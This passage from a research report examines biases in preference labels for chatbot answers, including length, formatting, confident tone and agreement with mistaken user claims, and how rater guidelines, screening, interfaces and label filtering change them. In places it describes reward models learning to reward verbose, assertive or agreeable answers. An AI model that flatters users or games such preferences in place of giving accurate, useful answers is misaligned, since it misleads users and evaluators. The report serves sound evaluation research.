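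The groups also differed in position bias. Both AI models tended to favour the first answer, while the experts leaned towards the second. In one passage, Wu and Aji describe the crowdworkers' bias as almost absent, and in another as a notable preference for the first answer. If the experts' preference for the second answer holds up in a larger sample, it is a real reversal between pools that judged the same kind of material. No group showed such a reversal for length.

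### Professionals who penalise short answers

Expertise doesn't always come with a weaker preference for longer answers. For *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 technology industry professionals and researchers with expertise in language models to compare concise and detailed answers from three chatbots with a standard set of GPT-4 answers, which averaged 364 words. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons. The table shows how often each kind of answer beat the standard one.

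| Chatbot | Professionals, concise | Professionals, detailed | GPT-4, concise | GPT-4, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 61.6% | 16.0% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.7% | 46.1% | 11.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 9.2% | 45.5% | 13.2% | 42.7% |

The professionals judged concise answers more harshly than GPT-4 did, for all three chatbots. The difference between concise and detailed answers, measured in log-odds, was also larger in their labels. AI judges favoured longer answers more than experts did in both MultiPref and Wu and Aji's data, but that finding does not hold everywhere.

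Some of the preference for longer answers is justified, because a concise answer to a difficult question may leave out something useful. Hu and colleagues argue that length affects the choice mainly through the amount of information in an answer. Both the professionals and GPT-4 had heavily penalized concise answers when the alternative was longer. When they repeated the comparison with standard answers of roughly the same length, GPT-4's concise answers won 29.6% of the time with the professionals as judges and 28.4% with GPT-4 as the judge. These rates were about 19 and 12 percentage points higher than before.

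The professionals in this study may differ from the MultiPref experts in knowledge, but the questions and answers also differ. Experts might give length less weight than other people do, or about the same, but they did not favour brevity in any of these studies.

### Voters and participants from other populations

Outside these controlled comparisons, the evidence comes from groups who judged different answers to different questions. Findeis and colleagues analysed a sample of English Arena conversations from June to August 2024. Like the MultiPref raters, Arena visitors favoured structured formatting and verbosity. They also favoured answers with more examples (0.10) and disfavoured answers that were concise (−0.09), were evasive (−0.07) or admitted uncertainty (−0.05).

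PRISM is a dataset of about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial or value-laden subjects, with demographic details about the participants. PRISM's participants and Arena's visitors both preferred verbosity, confidence and factual correctness, but PRISM's participants favoured more polite and less casual language.

People from more varied backgrounds may care more about courtesy, but the subject of the conversations could also explain the difference, because someone who asks about a divisive issue may want a more careful tone than someone who asks for a recipe. Findeis and colleagues warn that the same annotators may encourage different traits in different contexts. Politeness is also hard to measure. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of Arena pairs by hand, their agreement on whether politeness was relevant to a given pair was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.09).

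The similarities are harder to explain away, because PRISM's participants discussed subjects on which people's values conflict and still, on average, favoured longer and more confident answers. So a population can disagree about values without its average preference in style changing to match. That average could still hide differences between countries, and detecting them would require a separate estimate for each country.

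Votes on Compar:IA extend the comparison to French. Zilinskas and colleagues collected 137,293 votes that picked a winner, and fitted a model with 13 features of formatting, length and language to the 127,092 that had all the necessary measurements. An increase of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8.3% higher odds. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, the one with more bold type would have a 52.6% chance of winning, and the longer one 52.0%.

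Varied vocabulary had the largest reliable effect, at 16.8%. The researchers measured it as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, so it depends very little on the answer's total length. Findeis and colleagues didn't test this trait, so it is unclear from these studies whether English-speaking raters share the preference. Varied vocabulary may also reflect specific, informative writing, in which case the voters were rewarding quality.

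### Variation within the French votes

French voters favored bold type more when they voted after one turn of conversation than after several. In the full model, bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of a response winning after one turn, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. For length, the increases were 10.9% and 7.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

One interpretation is that people look past formatting once they have read more. Another is that users who choose to continue a conversation have different habits, or harder questions, than those who vote at once. Only about 11% of the votes came after several turns. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to assign people to short and long conversations at random.

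The subject of the question also matters. In a model with only formatting features, the increase in odds from bold type ranged from 15.0% for questions about education to 63.7% for politics and government. Zilinskas and colleagues caution against relying heavily on the ranking of subjects because the estimates for the smaller ones are imprecise. But the estimate for bold type was positive in every subject, so its direction is more stable than its size.

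This variation complicates any comparison of populations. If people in two countries had identical tastes, but those in one asked mainly about politics and those in the other about schoolwork, the two countries' average biases would still differ.

Even small biases can affect a ranking. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all 13 features, 36 of 116 chatbots moved ten places or more. gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and gpt-5.3 rose 43. The adjusted ranking matched independent tests of ability no better than the original did, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the removed effect was bias and how much was a deserved reward for clear presentation.

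They also compared the French ranking with Arena's. Among the 49 chatbots in both, the unadjusted rankings had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. After adjustment for formatting in the French ranking and for style in Arena's, the correlation was 0.81. If the two groups of voters disagreed mainly because they had different tastes in formatting, the adjustments should have brought the rankings much closer. Most of the disagreement must have other sources, such as the language of the conversations or the questions people ask.

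### Which sizes can be compared

Verbosity has a strength of 0.16 in Arena and 0.37 among MultiPref's non-experts. Strength depends on how often the answers differ and how often people declare a tie, as well as on how much people care about length, so the gap does not show that Arena's visitors care less than half as much. About 29% of the Arena comparisons lack a usable vote, so the strength there could not exceed 0.71 even if visitors always picked the longer answer.

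The French percentages are on a different scale from strength. They are changes in odds after adjustment for the chatbot and for other features, while strength is not adjusted for either. Without the adjustment for the chatbot, the French estimate for bold type would be 29.1% instead of 11.0%, because chatbots that use a lot of bold type also tend to win for other reasons. The French percentages also can't be compared numerically with Arena's own coefficients, because of the difference in standardisation described earlier.

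Sizes can therefore be compared with reasonable confidence only between groups who judged the same pairs, as in MultiPref, or between subsets of one dataset that share a model, such as the French votes after one turn and after several. The people and questions may differ between the French subsets too. Across the remaining datasets, only the directions are informative, and for length they agree.

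### Fourteen older datasets

The preference for length also appears in the public data that many developers used to train reward models. Hu and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in 14 datasets that were popular in 2024 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. They found that the preferred answers were generally longer, which they interpret as a sign of bias in human labelling.

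However, the 14 datasets do not represent 14 separate groups of people. Two are versions of the same collection, and several others merge existing datasets. One takes its labels from a reward model. In another, the compilers replaced the preferred answers with new ones from GPT-4, so any difference in length may only show that GPT-4 wrote longer answers than the other model. The comparison also does not control for quality. It shows that preferred answers tended to be longer in almost every popular dataset available for training reward models at the time, but it adds little to what the studies of named groups show about people.

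Anthropic's HH-RLHF data may be a partial exception. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on it and added four measured features: length, toxicity, signs of a refusal, and similarity between the prompt and the answer. They report that single features had weak effects, although combinations mattered. A weak effect in the reward models is only indirect evidence about the crowdworkers. The dataset also covers safety as well as helpfulness, so a rater who prefers a brief refusal to a long harmful answer will make the average preference for length look smaller.

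None of the groups in these studies preferred shorter answers on ordinary material. The closest to a contrary result is the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues described earlier, in which people did not on average favour answers that a language model had rewritten to exaggerate a single feature. Perhaps most populations like the examples and explanations that usually make an answer longer, rather than length itself. That preference would still teach a reward model to score longer answers higher.

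### Confident tone

Confidence is a harder case than length, because raters need to know whether the confidence is justified. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared crowdworkers' judgements with their own. They instructed several chatbots to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid the instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves for each type of error.

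Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also believed that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, but the crowdworkers seem to have taken the hesitant tone as a sign of inaccuracy.

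Carelessness alone does not explain the bias. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, some pairs included an answer to a different question. Crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the answers. But they also marked misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Their bad overall impression had apparently affected their judgement of the facts, and a hesitant tone could lower factuality ratings in the same way.

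Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the crowdworkers' scores for overall quality. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run in either direction, since people may perceive a good answer as more assertive. They also describe their own checks as not strictly unbiased. The study shows that people who check facts carefully are harder to fool with a confident tone. But Hosking and colleagues marked errors without scoring overall quality, so it's unknown whether they too would have preferred the assertive answers.

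Findeis and colleagues analysed preferences for confident statements in several datasets. Arena's visitors and PRISM's participants both favoured such statements. In MultiPref, the strength of this preference varied by no more than 0.06 between experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. These results suggest that the direction of the preference is stable, but confidence is hard to measure. The two researchers who labelled Arena pairs by hand agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time, compared with 89% for verbosity. Measurement errors would hide small differences between groups and could hide fairly large ones.

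### Agreement with the user

Of the four main biases, agreement with the user shows the clearest sign of varying between populations, but the comparisons for it are also the weakest. Findeis and colleagues included it among their 40 traits, but it was not one of the five that Arena's visitors favoured most, so its strength there was at most about 0.10. A low figure is likely whatever people's tastes, because many prompts ask for information and contain no opinion to agree with.

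The analysis by Bhattacharjee and colleagues described earlier is more informative. The gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, the dataset with raters in five countries. Community Alignment's raters are therefore the best candidates for a population without a preference for more agreeable answers.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the two datasets differ in how many comparisons were ties, since ties shrink the gap. Suppose 40% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF were ties. A gap of 10.6 points would then mean that raters chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of the rest. The same 59% would produce a gap of only 1.5 points in Community Alignment if just over 90% of its comparisons were ties. Raters with identical tastes could therefore have produced both figures, if the two answers in Community Alignment's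 pairs seldom differed in how much they agreed with the user.

Ties can't explain a change in the direction of a preference. On mistaken moral claims, for example, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer and Community Alignment's raters did not. The gap of 2.3 points against agreement in Community Alignment is small enough to be compatible with no preference, but the difference from Arena is large. Culture, the prompts, the answers or the instructions to raters might explain that difference.

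Different preferences for length could also contribute. If agreeable answers tend to be shorter, as Lamparth and colleagues found in answers to Reddit users, a population that strongly prefers long answers would appear to like agreement less than one with a weaker preference, even if both liked agreement equally. Researchers could test this by asking raters from several countries to judge the same pairs of answers, equal in length and differing only in whether they accept the user's mistaken claim.

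## Changing the guidelines, the screening and the labelling company

Paid raters seldom judge answers purely by their own taste. The organisation that hires them writes guidelines, tests whether the raters understand them, and discards some of the labels. Any of these steps could weaken, strengthen or reverse a bias, so two developers who hire similar people can get different labels.

### From contract to finished labels

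Lambert describes how developers buy preference data from labelling companies. The two sides first agree on instructions, which are often intricate and cover many corner cases and priorities. OpenAI published a well-known example, written for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first weekly batches are for calibration, and developers expect to discard a larger share of these than of later batches. If developers keep some of the early labels, even a single contract can mix labels from slightly different versions of the task.

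*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one of the fuller accounts of this process. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions labelled 40,476 pairs of answers. Scale AI managed the raters for general questions, science and code, and a company called Translated managed those for 13 languages other than English.

1. The companies recruited raters. Science questions required a relevant degree, code required experience in software engineering, and the other languages required fluency. For the first dataset in the series, raters also had to pass a training course and trial assignments before they could join.
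2. The rater checked whether to skip the task, for example because it contained personal data or asked for medical advice.
3. The rater scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and explained the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words.
4. The rater picked one of six grades of preference, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justified the choice in a sentence or two.
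5. After three to five raters had done this independently, the researchers kept the three labels closest to each other. They dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them.

The guidelines also contain worked examples that show raters how to weigh one fault against another. In one, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong. The second gets the date and the city right but names England as the winner. Raters should prefer the first answer, although it contains more mistakes, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

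### Rules that touch the known biases

Several of NVIDIA's rules concern features that raters are known to favour.

| Feature | Rule for raters | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length | It should usually have no direct effect on the ranking; between tied answers, slightly prefer the shorter | Weakens the preference for length |
| Formatting | Generally prefer answers that paragraphs, lists or tables make more readable | Strengthens the preference for formatting |
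| Confidence | If a question has no definite answer, generally prefer the answer that addresses the uncertainty | Weakens the preference for confidence |
| Agreement | If a question rests on a false premise, generally prefer the answer that addresses the mistake | Weakens the preference for agreement |

The formatting rule lets raters give the top grade, "much better", for a major difference in readability and formatting. They give the same grade when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. A rater who follows the rule will produce labels with a clear formatting coefficient. That rater has made no error on the view that Coyne calls extension, where raters stand in for the designers. Raters at another company, with no rule about formatting, might produce the same coefficient because they like lists, so the labels alone can't show whether a preference comes from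 the raters' own taste or from their instructions.

The guidelines contain two versions of the rule on length. One allows raters to prefer either the longer or the shorter answer when two are otherwise tied, while the other requires them to choose the shorter. Even if every rater follows the stricter version, it affects only ties. Suppose raters consider one pair in ten a tie and would otherwise pick the longer answer 60% of the time. Under the stricter version, the longer answer loses every tie and its overall share falls to 54%. The average bias shrinks by more than half, but raters still favour length as much as before in the other nine pairs out of ten.

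Raters who judged code or answers in languages other than English had additional rules. Code raters had to consider whether the code contained enough comments and followed established styles. Those judging other languages had to penalise answers in the wrong language. If a user wrote in Chinese, a reply in English lost two points and a reply in Japanese lost four, on the assumption that the user could probably read English.

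The raters' written justifications give some idea of what they paid attention to. Wang and colleagues found that 31.2% of the justifications contained at least one word about length or detail, such as "concise", "thorough" or "verbose". That is a large share for a feature that should rarely matter directly, but some of these raters were probably following the rules, because "detailed" can describe an answer that includes something the other left out.

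The share was 38.0% for code and 31.3% for general questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule about comments. Justifications for code were only about 8% longer, so their length is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The rule may well have made raters think more about detail, although programmers might do so without a rule. The word count also combines praise for long answers with praise for short ones, so we can't tell from it whether raters preferred longer or shorter answers.

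### Whether an instruction removes the bias

The best test of a warning about length would be to randomly assign raters to guidelines with or without it and compare their labels on the same pairs. There is little controlled evidence of this kind for preference labels. Developers seldom publish the information needed to produce it. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The closest evidence comes from studies that changed the instructions along with something else, or that tried to control a bias and reported how well they succeeded.

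Hosking and colleagues came closest to comparing two sets of instructions. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 900 answers from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten types of error each of the same answers contained. When the researchers used the errors to predict the quality scores, a refusal to answer lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's own material lowered it much less. Asking annotators to check for specific errors can therefore reveal faults that an overall quality score obscures.

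However, the list did not remove the bias towards confidence. In the experiment on tone described earlier, crowdworkers told to mark factual errors still missed more of them in assertive answers. An instruction can direct raters' attention to accuracy without giving them the knowledge to judge it. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and training for a knowledgeable group would partly prevent raters' general impression of an answer from affecting how they judge its separate qualities, but they did not test this.

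*EmPO* (2024) reports that survey design did not fully remove raters' bias towards long replies. The researchers trained chatbots to give empathetic replies, which people then rated on scales from 0 to 100. The main trained model's replies averaged 63 characters, while the untrained baseline's averaged 152. To reduce this difference, the researchers instructed the baseline to write shorter messages and capped its output, which lowered its average to 75 characters. Shortening the replies works whether or not raters follow instructions, but it suits evaluation better than collecting training data, where developers want labels on the answers their model normally gives.

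A third kind of evidence comes from relabelling old data. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), four people relabelled pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset without seeing the original labels. An algorithm had selected some of the pairs because their labels seemed likely to reflect a bias towards length or sycophancy, and the rest were chosen at random. The paper concludes that such biases are not uncommon in the original labels. But two of the four raters helped write the paper, and the raters differed from the original crowdworkers in more than their instructions. The paper also acknowledges that people interpret "helpful" differently.

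None of these studies isolates the effect of a single warning, but together they give reason to doubt that a sentence in the guidelines will remove a bias, especially when raters can't easily detect the fault the sentence describes. Lambert adds that developers often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters.

### Rubrics

A rubric constrains raters more than a warning does, because it fixes the criteria and leaves less room for a general impression. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested whether rubrics produce better judgements. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers from a single pool then either scored answers against an expert rubric or chose between two answers.

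The choices matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores, and took less than half as long. These percentages measure how well each method recovers quality, not how strongly it rewards length. They also depend on the particular rubrics and on whether the prompts produced three levels of quality, though a lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic.

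Yang and colleagues mention two reasons why rubrics can fail. Raters may let their overall impression influence the score for each criterion, and experts may recognise qualities that nobody thought to list. A rubric could also introduce its own length bias if it awards a point for each item covered and longer answers cover more items.

Medical answers are a counterexample. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, and that the chatbots' Bradley–Terry scores were negatively associated with their scores on the safety parts of a rubric. The rubric revealed a problem that the overall choices did not show. Whether a rubric improves on a simple choice seems to depend on whether the people writing it can state in advance what makes an answer good, which may be easier for clinical safety than for legal drafting.

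### Fact-checking

Many guidelines encourage raters to check facts, which should reduce their bias towards long and confident answers. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer answers are less accurate, as models add more speculative details. A rater who caught every error would therefore mark long answers down more often.

Raters don't catch every error. In the same study, raters with full internet access still disagreed about some of the individual statements they checked. One statement credited Pharaoh Ramesses III with stability. Some raters accepted it because he had defended Egypt against its enemies, while others thought it overstated because of the country's economic difficulties. In another case, some raters overlooked an award.

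Limited time can cancel the benefit of a fact-checking rule altogether. Suppose 5% of all claims are false, and a rater checks five claims per answer. In an answer with five claims, the rater will find all the errors, 0.25 on average. A longer answer with 20 claims contains one error on average, but the rater will still find only 0.25. The two answers will look equally accurate, although the longer one contains four times as many errors on average. To reduce the bias towards length, the rule would have to require more checking of longer answers, and the developer would have to pay for the extra work.

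### How screening selects a bias

Developers also shape labels by choosing who may give them. They can test applicants on items for which the researchers have written reference answers, and keep mixing such items into the later work. OpenAI's InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors and used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers. Developers can instead compare raters with each other and remove those who often disagree with the rest.

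Both methods catch people who click at random, but they also select raters by taste. In a hypothetical example, a pool contains equal numbers of three kinds of rater. In half of the test pairs, one answer is clearly better, and every rater picks it 90% of the time. In the other half, the two answers are equally good but differ in length, and the reference answer is either always the longer one or always the shorter one.

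| Kind of rater | Picks the longer of two equally good answers | Test score if the reference is the longer answer | Test score if the reference is the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours length | 80% | 85% | 55% |
| Slightly favours length | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Favours brevity | 30% | 60% | 80% |

Screening the same applicants at the same cut-off can produce pools with opposite length biases, depending on the references. Before screening, the pool picks the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time. If the references favour length, a 75% cut-off removes the raters who favour brevity, and the share rises to 70%. If the references favour brevity, only the raters who favour brevity pass, and the share falls to 30%.

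Both screened pools also look more reliable than the original one. On the equally good pairs, two random raters would agree 51% of the time in the original pool and 58% of the time in either screened pool, where raters' biases are more alike. A developer who looked only at agreement would consider both screenings a success and could not tell which of the two biases a screening had produced.

Screening without reference answers would usually favour the more common taste. In this example most raters prefer longer answers, so in a large pool the majority would nearly always choose the longer of two equally good answers. Removing raters who disagree with the majority would then have the same effect as a test whose reference answers favour length.

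Coyne's distinction helps to decide when this is a fault. Reference answers suit projects where raters extend the designers' judgement, because the designers want raters to share their views, including their taste in length. Checking agreement between raters also makes sense when there are facts to get right. But when raters are supposed to represent a population, their disagreement is part of the result, and Coyne considers agreement measures inappropriate.

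Even attentive raters disagree often enough that removing raters for disagreeing is risky. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recruited four computer science students who were keen to do the job well, and gave them clear guidelines, unlimited time and the chance to ask questions. The students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five qualities including reasoning and writing style.

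The students' agreement was measured for each quality and each of four pairs of chatbots. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, never exceeded 0.27 and was below zero in 5 of the 20 cases. A filter for disagreement would have treated these students much like people who vote at random. This fits the finding by Ghafouri and colleagues that removing inconsistent raters changed many majority verdicts about harm, as described at the start of the report.

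Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how raters rank whole chatbots instead of how they judge single pairs. People who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which systems are better, so someone whose ranking looks random is probably careless. This method would avoid screening out thoughtful raters who have unusual views on some questions. It might still screen out raters who prefer short answers, because that preference also changes their ranking if some chatbots write more than others.

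Strict screening for careful annotators does not remove the biases they share. Hosking and colleagues hired only native English speakers with a perfect approval record on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, but these crowdworkers still trusted assertive answers too much.

Training could even make a bias look larger. If it makes raters more consistent without changing their priorities, their noise scale falls and every coefficient rises, but the ratios between coefficients stay the same.

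### How filtering labels inflates agreement

Discarding individual labels raises agreement even more than discarding raters. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers. At least three of them must agree, so a developer who keeps the three most similar labels will find perfect agreement on every pair of answers.

The effect is smaller with NVIDIA's six grades, but still large. If five raters picked among the grades at random, keeping the three closest labels would produce a quadratically weighted kappa of about 0.88, compared with the published figure of 0.89 for HelpSteer3. This version of Cohen's kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With random labels, the rule about labels more than two points apart would exclude no pairs.

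A kappa of 0.89 after such filtering is almost no evidence of how well the raters agreed beforehand. Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons for the high agreement. Some pairs had only three or four labels, though, which left fewer to choose from when filtering. The raters were certainly not choosing at random, because reward models trained on their labels reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, an independent test, which would be impossible with random labels.

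Agreement is much lower in unfiltered data. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained all the individual labels for HelpSteer2, the previous dataset in NVIDIA's series, including those NVIDIA had left out of its release. The weighted kappa was 0.389. The published figure for HelpSteer2-Preference, which applies the filter to labels on much the same material, is 0.878. The two figures also differ in method, since Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from separate helpfulness scores, while the HelpSteer2-Preference figure comes from direct comparisons.

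Combining several labels also changes the size of a measured bias. If each rater picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the majority of five independent raters will pick it 68% of the time, so the bias grows from 10 to 18 points above chance without any change in the raters' preferences. Similarly, if each rater picks the correct answer 80% of the time, the majority will pick it 94% of the time. Both effects roughly double in log-odds, as they would if the raters had become more careful. A dataset with one label per pair and a dataset with a majority of five can therefore have different coefficients even if the same people labelled both.

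### Two workforces compared

Zhang and colleagues also examined why raters disagree in two datasets labelled by different workforces. Each pair in MultiPref received four labels from a pool of 189 raters recruited through Prolific. Each pair in HelpSteer2 received three to five from a pool of roughly 1,000 American crowdworkers recruited through Scale AI. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the apparent causes, allowing several per pair.

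| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Length was the most common cause in both workforces, and complexity was equally common in each. The largest differences, in refusals and safety, probably come from the prompts, because MultiPref includes some from a dataset that Anthropic designed to test harmlessness. The gap in formatting could be due to chance, since the researchers sampled only 50 to 100 pairs from each dataset. They also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

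MultiPref's raters favour longer answers on average, but length is also what they most often disagree about. A pool can have a stable average bias that many of its members don't share, and filtering for agreement affects these members most. If developers drop the pairs on which raters disagree, they remove many of the cases in which someone preferred the shorter answer, which makes the preference for length look more widespread than it is.

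The columns are similar, which is moderate evidence that the main sources of disagreement remain when the workforce changes. It does not show that the biases are equally strong, because the two workforces judged different pairs and answered different questions.

### Two labelling companies in one dataset

Scale AI and Translated both labelled data for HelpSteer3, under broadly the same guidelines. Scale AI's raters mostly chose "better", the middle grade, for one answer or the other, while the labels from Translated's raters clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, and that the multilingual questions given to Translated's raters may have been easier, so that the two answers differed less. Those questions came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations from the early months of ChatGPT.

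Neither explanation fits all the data. The labels in HelpSteer2-Preference also cluster around a tie, although HelpSteer2's raters came from Scale AI. Scale AI might have changed its training in the meantime, but the choice of company alone doesn't predict the pattern. The questions about code also came from ShareGPT, but their labels show the strong judgements. The remaining possible causes are the difficulty of the multilingual questions in particular, or a habit of Translated's raters. NVIDIA would have to give both companies the same pairs to separate the two.

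The difference matters less if a developer records only which answer won, because strong and slight preferences then count equally. If a developer trains a reward model on the grades, a company whose raters use extreme grades will have more influence, and so will its raters' biases.

Position bias seems to differ little between the companies, judging by the average ratings. On the scale from −3 to 3, where a positive average means that raters leaned towards the second answer, the average was 0.03 for Scale AI's general questions and 0.04 for Translated's. The average furthest from zero was −0.13, for Scale AI's code questions. Wang and colleagues point out that uneven placement of strong and weak models could also produce averages like these.

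A labelling company's name is a poor description of its rater pool. Americans made up 57% of the raters for Scale AI's general questions but 25% of the raters for code, where 20% were in India and 15% in Egypt. A developer who hires the same company again for a different kind of task may get quite different people.

In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, human raters from another workforce also slightly favoured the longer of two answers, and did so a little more than AI models. The preference grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the gap exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspect that some very long answers contained gibberish, because chatbots were weak in several of the languages.

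### Raters who use chatbots

Companies also have to prevent raters from handing the work to a chatbot. NVIDIA allowed web searches but banned language models, and both of its suppliers took measures to enforce the ban. A rater who breaks such a rule replaces their own biases with a model's, and the dataset doesn't show the change.

How much this would change the labels depends on how far the model's preferences differ from the annotators'. In MultiPref, GPT-4-Turbo favoured structured formatting only slightly more than the non-experts did. If a fifth of the non-experts' labels had come from that model, the strength of their preference would have risen by less than 0.01. The gap was wider in Wu and Aji's comparisons. The average Elo advantage of a long answer over a short one corresponds to a 63% chance of winning with crowdworkers as judges and 86% with GPT-4. Replacing a fifth of the crowdworkers'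 labels with GPT-4's would have raised their figure to about 68%.

Screening for agreement would make this problem worse. In that study, GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other far more than the crowdworkers agreed with the experts, and raters who consult the same chatbot would agree even more closely. A developer who removes the raters with the lowest agreement would tend to keep those who copy from a chatbot and dismiss some who read the answers themselves.

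## Changing the interface and the form of the question

The same person, following the same guidelines, may label a pair of answers differently if the interface changes. The interface determines how much of each answer the rater sees at once, which question comes first and which buttons are available. Any of these could change a bias without changing the rater's tastes.

### What the rater sees

A rater who sees two answers side by side can tell which is longer before reading either, while a rater who sees them one after the other has to remember the first when reading the second. A developer can also have raters score each answer on its own, so that they have no second answer to compare its length with.

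Chatbots mark bold type and headings with symbols such as asterisks and hash signs. The same raters could favour formatted answers when the interface renders these symbols as formatting, but find them irritating when it displays the raw text and the symbols appear as stray punctuation.

Without a tie button, a rater who sees no difference must still pick an answer, and can easily decide by length or layout. A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" lets the rater mark such a choice as weak, but this only helps if the developer uses the grades in training.

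*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects votes on code through an extension to a code editor, which displays two suggested completions, one above the other. The programmer accepts the upper one with Tab or the lower one with Shift and Tab, and the software counts this as a vote. The researchers randomise which model's code goes on top, and they hold back the faster completion until the slower one is ready so that speed can't influence the choice. But the median vote came seven seconds after the code appeared, so most votes probably reflect how the code looked to someone who hadn't run it.

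### Scoring answers singly or choosing between them

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether people give the same labels when the form of the question changes. They took 720 prompts, each with two answers, from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. The 33 raters were students on a graduate computer science course who attended an hour of training. The researchers asked them about "quality" and deliberately left the word open to interpretation.

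Each student labelled 40 prompts in two formats, at different times and in a different order. In the single format, they scored one answer at a time from 1 to 5. In the paired format, they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. Two students labelled every item.

| Agreement between two raters | Single scores | Paired choices |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for scores or graded choices | 0.48 | 0.43 |
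| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |

For the single format, Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred a preference from the two scores and treated equal scores as no preference. They found no evidence that paired choices are more reliable, although developers often prefer them for that reason.

However, the same rater's preferences matched across the two formats in only 60% of cases. In 28%, the rater had a preference in one format but none in the other, and in 12% the rater switched from one answer to the other.

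A student's choices in the two formats matched about as often as two students' choices in the same format. Some of this inconsistency would probably occur without a change of format, because people also contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice. The students did not repeat either task, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also listed the items on which raters disagreed most in each format. The overlap between the lists was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical lists. They conclude that an item's difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the item itself. Two unrelated lists of roughly these sizes would overlap by a little over 0.1, so some items seem difficult in both formats. With only two raters per item, one careless score can put an item on a list, which would lower the overlap even between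 two rounds of the same task.

A developer who removes items that are ambiguous under one format risks leaving in many that would be ambiguous under the other. Pooling the labels from both formats barely changed agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for paired choices alone).

The study did not measure length, formatting, confidence or agreement with the user, so it does not show what happens to particular biases. If the reversals favoured longer and shorter answers equally often, the average length bias would not change. If they all favoured the longer answer in the paired format, raters would choose it up to 12 percentage points more often in that format. The labels are public, so other researchers could check.

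The two formats look much more alike in Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Scale AI's raters scored each answer for helpfulness and then chose between the two. The correlation between the difference in scores and the strength of preference was 0.90, compared with 0.55 for the students. But Scale AI's raters saw both answers while scoring and chose right afterwards, so they could easily keep their scores and choices consistent. The published figure also uses averages over several raters, which removes much of the individual inconsistency.

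### Ties and forced choices

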